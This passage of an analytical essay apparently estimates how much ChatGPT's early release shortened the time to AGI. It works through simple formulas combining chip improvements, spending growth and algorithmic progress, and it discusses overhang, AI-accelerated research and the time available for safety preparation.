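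Insiders also tend to confuse being first with being necessary. Hassabis has said that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry (transcript in Versolexis). If that meant they made 90% of all progress over ten years, and nobody would have replaced them, then the formula for turning a share of progress into a timeline shift would imply that they brought AGI ninety years closer. That is implausible, because other researchers would have made many of the same discoveries within a few years. The 90% also covers all of Google's AI research, so it doesn't measure DeepMind's share of the credit.

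## How an earlier chatbot translates into earlier AGI

Most estimates of OpenAI's effect measure how much sooner people got a chatbot. Karnofsky doubted that AGI would come sooner by the same amount. The rough estimate that converted ChatGPT's extra investment into weeks covered only a small change in spending. If Google had taken several more years to produce its own ChatGPT, as it might have, the delay would also have affected research and left time for chips to improve.

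### If only chips matter, or only ideas

The LessWrong commenter who guessed that OpenAI had shortened the time to AGI by three to seven years described two simplified worlds. The commenter called both false, but found them easier to think about than the real world.

If compute is what limits progress, AGI arrives once computing power is cheap enough, whatever anyone does before then. A company that builds a language model early only pays more for something that would later have been cheap. An earlier chatbot therefore doesn't change when AGI arrives, though it gives people an early look at what is coming.

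In an insight-limited world, the price of chips is irrelevant. To reach AGI, researchers have to take a series of steps, such as inventing the transformer, developing RLHF and going from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If OpenAI took one of these steps three years early, and every later step takes as long as it would have anyway, AGI comes three years early.

The commenter thought the real world was closer to the insight-limited one. But going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took little new insight and a lot of money. Spending can grow much faster than chips improve and depends on what investors believe, so it's better to treat it separately from chips and ideas.

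### A model with chips, spending and ideas

We can combine the three in a simple formula, which is our own illustration and not a published forecast. It assumes that AGI arrives after a fixed amount of AI progress, measured in powers of ten of computing power. Each year, cheaper chips add h powers of ten, higher spending adds s, and better algorithms add a. An algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the computing power adds one power of ten.

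Now suppose the first successful chatbot comes d years late. Chips improve on schedule. Spending doesn't start to grow until the chatbot appears, and a fraction f of algorithmic progress waits for it too. On the date when AGI would otherwise have arrived, the world is short by d(s + fa) powers of ten. It makes up the shortfall at its normal pace of h + s + a a year, so

timeline shift = d(s + fa) / (h + s + a).

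With a delay of three years, h = 0.15, s = 0.45, a = 0.5 and f = 0.5, the shift is 3 × 0.7 / 1.1, or about 1.9 years. The same formula gives no shift if only chips improve, because s and a are then zero, and the full three years if only ideas matter and all of them wait for the chatbot.

Spending can't keep growing forever, however. If it reaches the same ceiling with or without the delay, and does so before AGI, the late start no longer affects how much companies spend. Only the lost algorithmic progress still matters, and the formula becomes

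timeline shift = fda / (h + a),

which gives about 1.2 years for the same numbers.

Both formulas simplify by treating a power of ten from any source as equally useful, and the first also assumes that spending wouldn't have grown at all during the delay. If spending had grown at half its usual rate, the 1.9 years would fall to 1.3.

### What current growth rates give

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and the cost of training the largest models is growing 3.5-fold a year. That makes h about 0.17 and s about 0.54. Multiplying the two growth rates gives slightly over fivefold growth in computing power a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate figure for training runs.

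The pace of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly a three- to fourfold gain in efficiency each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. His figure includes the training that follows text prediction, as well as gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold, but it measures how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Matching an earlier model may be easier than advancing the frontier.

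Under Ho's guess, a equals 1. With the new numbers, a three-year delay in the chatbot delays AGI by 1.8 years, or by 1.3 if spending reaches its ceiling first. These results are close to those with the older numbers, even though a has doubled, because faster algorithmic progress means that the world loses more during the delay but makes up the loss sooner. Over Ho's whole range, from twofold to fiftyfold, the 1.8-year figure varies only between 1.7 and 2.0.

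The fraction f matters far more:

| Share of algorithmic progress that waits for the chatbot (f) | AGI delay if spending is still growing, years | AGI delay if spending has reached its ceiling, years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The ceiling also makes a big difference when f is low. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to $1.8 trillion in six years, so spending can't grow at this rate for much longer. The middle column is most relevant to someone who expects AGI before 2030, and the last column to someone who expects it in the 2040s.

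### How much algorithmic progress depends on computing power

A late boom would have left AI companies with less computing power for several years, so f depends on how much of the algorithmic progress in those years required the computing power they would have lacked.

Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of that period to find out where the gains came from. Together the improvements made the small models only about eight times as efficient.

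Most of the missing gain seemed to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with computing power. In the experiments, the advantage was eightfold for weaker models and 29-fold for better ones. Extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, well below that of the largest, it was 352-fold. DeepMind's discovery of a better balance between model size and training text, which also matters more for bigger models, added a further factor of 3.7. Measured in powers of ten, these two changes accounted for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The apparently steady stream of new ideas may largely have been these two, whose benefits grew as companies spent more.

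Ho points out that the result depends on extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude of computing power. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The study also covers progress only up to 2023 and didn't test better data or reasoning models. It accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

If Gundlach and his colleagues are right, f is high but below 1. Computing power grows through better chips as well as more spending, and chips would have kept improving during the delay. At Epoch AI's growth rates, spending accounts for about 76% of the growth in computing power (0.54 out of 0.71). If algorithmic gains follow computing power, f is therefore about 0.76, and a three-year delay in the chatbot delays AGI by about 2.3 years.

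If spending has a ceiling, though, the same finding implies almost no delay. A company that already knows about the transformer gets the transformer's full advantage as soon as it can afford a large enough training run. These algorithmic gains would therefore have caught up once spending did, and the last column of the table would overstate the loss.

Lost progress is harder to recover if discoveries require computing power, because researchers then have to run the missing experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on the computing power available for experiments. They measured AI's ability by the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate. In this model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of task length. When they added human researchers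 as an input, that growth still fell by about 45%.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. The projected arrival of AI that can do a month-long task half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. But the strong dependence on computing power is an assumption of the model. When they checked it against two families of published AI models, task length rose with computing power roughly as they expected. Because each family used the same algorithms throughout, the check couldn't show whether discovering better algorithms takes more computing power.

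In their model, research also catches up until it is only months behind computing power, as long as computing power keeps growing quickly. A late boom would then delay AGI by less time than it would take to repeat all the missing years of research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that many algorithmic improvements can be developed with few chips. It lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power their inventors used. About half would still have been possible with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter required almost no computation.

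This suggests a lower f, but Barnett counted only published experiments. He couldn't include failed attempts, unpublished work at the leading labs, or later tests of whether an idea still worked in bigger models. He also gave every improvement equal weight, although some matter far more than others. And among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper.

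The transformer shows how Barnett and Gundlach can both be right. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations on a machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3 took more than seven thousand times as many. A small team could afford to invent the transformer, but only a company with a lot of money could get most of its value. Other ideas wouldn't have looked worthwhile without large models. Ho thinks RLHF and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

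Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, which they could hardly have done before the boom. They also train smaller models on the output of larger ones. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability for 3% of the training computation, but it required training the original first.

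On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have looked for different ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that algorithms may work best at large scale because labs expected to keep getting more computing power, so nobody had much reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs. If the boom had come later, researchers would have had more reason to look for such algorithms, which would have replaced some of the progress that seems to depend on spending.

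Recent progress also casts doubt on a very tight link between AI progress and computing power. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The computing power used in training kept growing about fivefold a year. Companies used more computing power to run reasoning models, but a new training method evidently mattered too.

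A value of f between a half and three quarters seems reasonable while spending is still growing. That would make the AGI delay about 60% to 75% of the chatbot delay. After spending reaches a ceiling, f should be lower, because companies can quickly recover the gains that depend only on a bigger training run.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The formulas assume a constant pace of algorithmic progress, but AI has begun to help with AI research. Better AI could then produce better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up even when the numbers of researchers and chips don't grow.

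They estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. To see how close we are, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, a figure Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they expect the benefit from each point to keep growing.

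The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Using Ho's tenfold figure instead lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. This doesn't mean that the acceleration has begun. If much of the tenfold gain came from bigger training runs, it is weak evidence of what extra research could achieve with the same chips. But the rate of efficiency gains, which hardly affected the simple formula, could determine whether the acceleration happens.

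If AI progress does take off before AGI, most of the delay from a late chatbot remains. Suppose the acceleration starts after a fixed amount of progress. The first formula doesn't depend on how much progress AGI requires, so the acceleration also starts 1.8 years later. After that, AI improves so fast that the world with the late chatbot has little time to catch up. If the acceleration takes a year to produce AGI in our world, and better chips cut that to nine months in the other, AGI still comes about 1.6 years later in the other world. Without the acceleration, spending might have reached its ceiling first and reduced the delay further.

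AI research may also stay dependent on things that AI can't quickly supply. Cunningham and his colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. If experiments on big computers remain the bottleneck, the size of the chip supply and how long ago the boom began will still matter.

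### Whether a late start catches up

A late start could leave an overhang of unused capacity, like the one Jones feared after GPT-3. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a government limit on training would lead to rapid progress later only if the limit ended suddenly and progress could catch up with where it would have been without the limit. The effect can be similar if companies don't realise what language models can do. Chips and ideas keep improving while spending stays low, and spending can then grow very fast once companies find out.

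Our first formula leaves this out, since it assumes that spending grows at the usual rate after a late start. With the current numbers, the late world would reach AGI 1.8 years later than ours, but its training run would cost about a quarter as much, because its chips would be twice as good for the money and its algorithms about twice as efficient. At that price, companies could probably afford to get AGI sooner by spending more.

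This is partly why Christiano thought that faster progress later would "claw back most of the benefits" of holding AI back. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he wrote that he would rather have transformative AI when a training run costs $10 billion than $1 billion, because the cheaper run leaves more room for a sudden jump.

The faster the late starters can increase their spending, the more of the delay disappears. After three years without growth, the largest training run would cost 1/43 as much as it otherwise would have. If its cost then grew tenfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, catching up would take another three and a half years. OpenAI made a similar jump with GPT-3, but a company can do that only until it runs out of existing chips. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down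 due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years.

There is little evidence that technologies usually catch up after being held back. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. He also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He found no clear examples. The closest was the land speed record. The discussion of his post produced another possible case, the tonnage of the US navy between the world wars, but most other great powers' navies didn't follow that pattern.

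AI may be more likely than most technologies to catch up after a late start, because video game sales were already funding better chips. The largest training runs grew tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, twice as fast as now, which looks like people making up for lost time. But the sudden scale-up that Jones had feared didn't happen.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people who worry about overhang often assume a side effect of slowing down is bigger than the slowdown itself. It could be, but that claim needs evidence. In our model, even if spending recovers completely, a world where the chatbot came late can at most catch up with ours, so it can't reach AGI earlier.

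In a 2025 forum exchange, a defender of the labs argued that a later start would have benefited from better chips. A critic answered that the race after ChatGPT had itself led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips. The defender accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought that an earlier start meant slower progress afterwards.

Epoch AI's figures support the critic on the number of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Without the boom, far fewer AI chips would have been available once people wanted them. The evidence is weaker on the quality of the chips. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Some of that gain may be due to money that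 arrived after ChatGPT, but Nvidia would have kept improving its chips without it.

We can add this to the model by assuming that a later chatbot also delays half of the improvement in chips. The delay in AGI then rises from 1.8 to 2.0 years, or from 1.3 to 1.5 with a spending ceiling. The change is small because better value for money is the smallest of the three sources of progress. The shortage of chips and data centres probably matters more, since it limits how quickly spending can catch up.

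### Time to prepare

AGI could arrive earlier without an equal loss of useful time to prepare for it. Another commenter in the 2023 LessWrong thread argued that language models had overturned many earlier assumptions about how AI would work, so most safety research done before them would have been a dead end. If so, losing some of the years before language models did little harm. The commenter who had made the three-to-seven-year estimate agreed that it was fair to focus on the time between when researchers can make real technical progress and when AGI arrives.

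An earlier chatbot can bring AGI closer and still lengthen the gap between the chatbot and AGI. With current growth rates and f = 0.5, a chatbot that comes three years early brings AGI 1.8 years closer, so the gap grows by 1.2 years. In a compute-limited world, it grows by the full three years. In an insight-limited world, it doesn't change, because AGI also comes three years early. The commenter thought the last case was the most realistic, since language models are impressive and useful enough to set off the work that leads to AGI.

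The same reasoning applies to public alarm. ChatGPT made many people take AI seriously, but a later chatbot would probably have alarmed them too. An argument quoted in the thread is that if progress had been slower, people might have become frightened at the same level of AI ability, only later. In that case, an early release gives people more time between the warning and AGI only if it brings the warning forward by more than it brings AGI forward.

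Some useful research happened before language models worked well, but it became much more productive once they improved. Christiano first wrote about the ideas behind RLHF in 2015. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried them on a language model built from LSTMs, but the results weren't promising enough to continue on a larger scale. The team finished its first language-model project in 2019, with better models.

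In the 1.8-year example, the early chatbot replaces three years of preparation before language models with 1.2 years of preparation after them. This helps only if a year before language models is worth less than about 40% of a year after them. With the spending ceiling, the threshold is about 57%. Christiano probably thought that the early years were worth less than either figure. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when people could study systems much closer to being dangerous, and he remembered that in 2018 there "just wasn't that much" work on reducing AI risk to lose.
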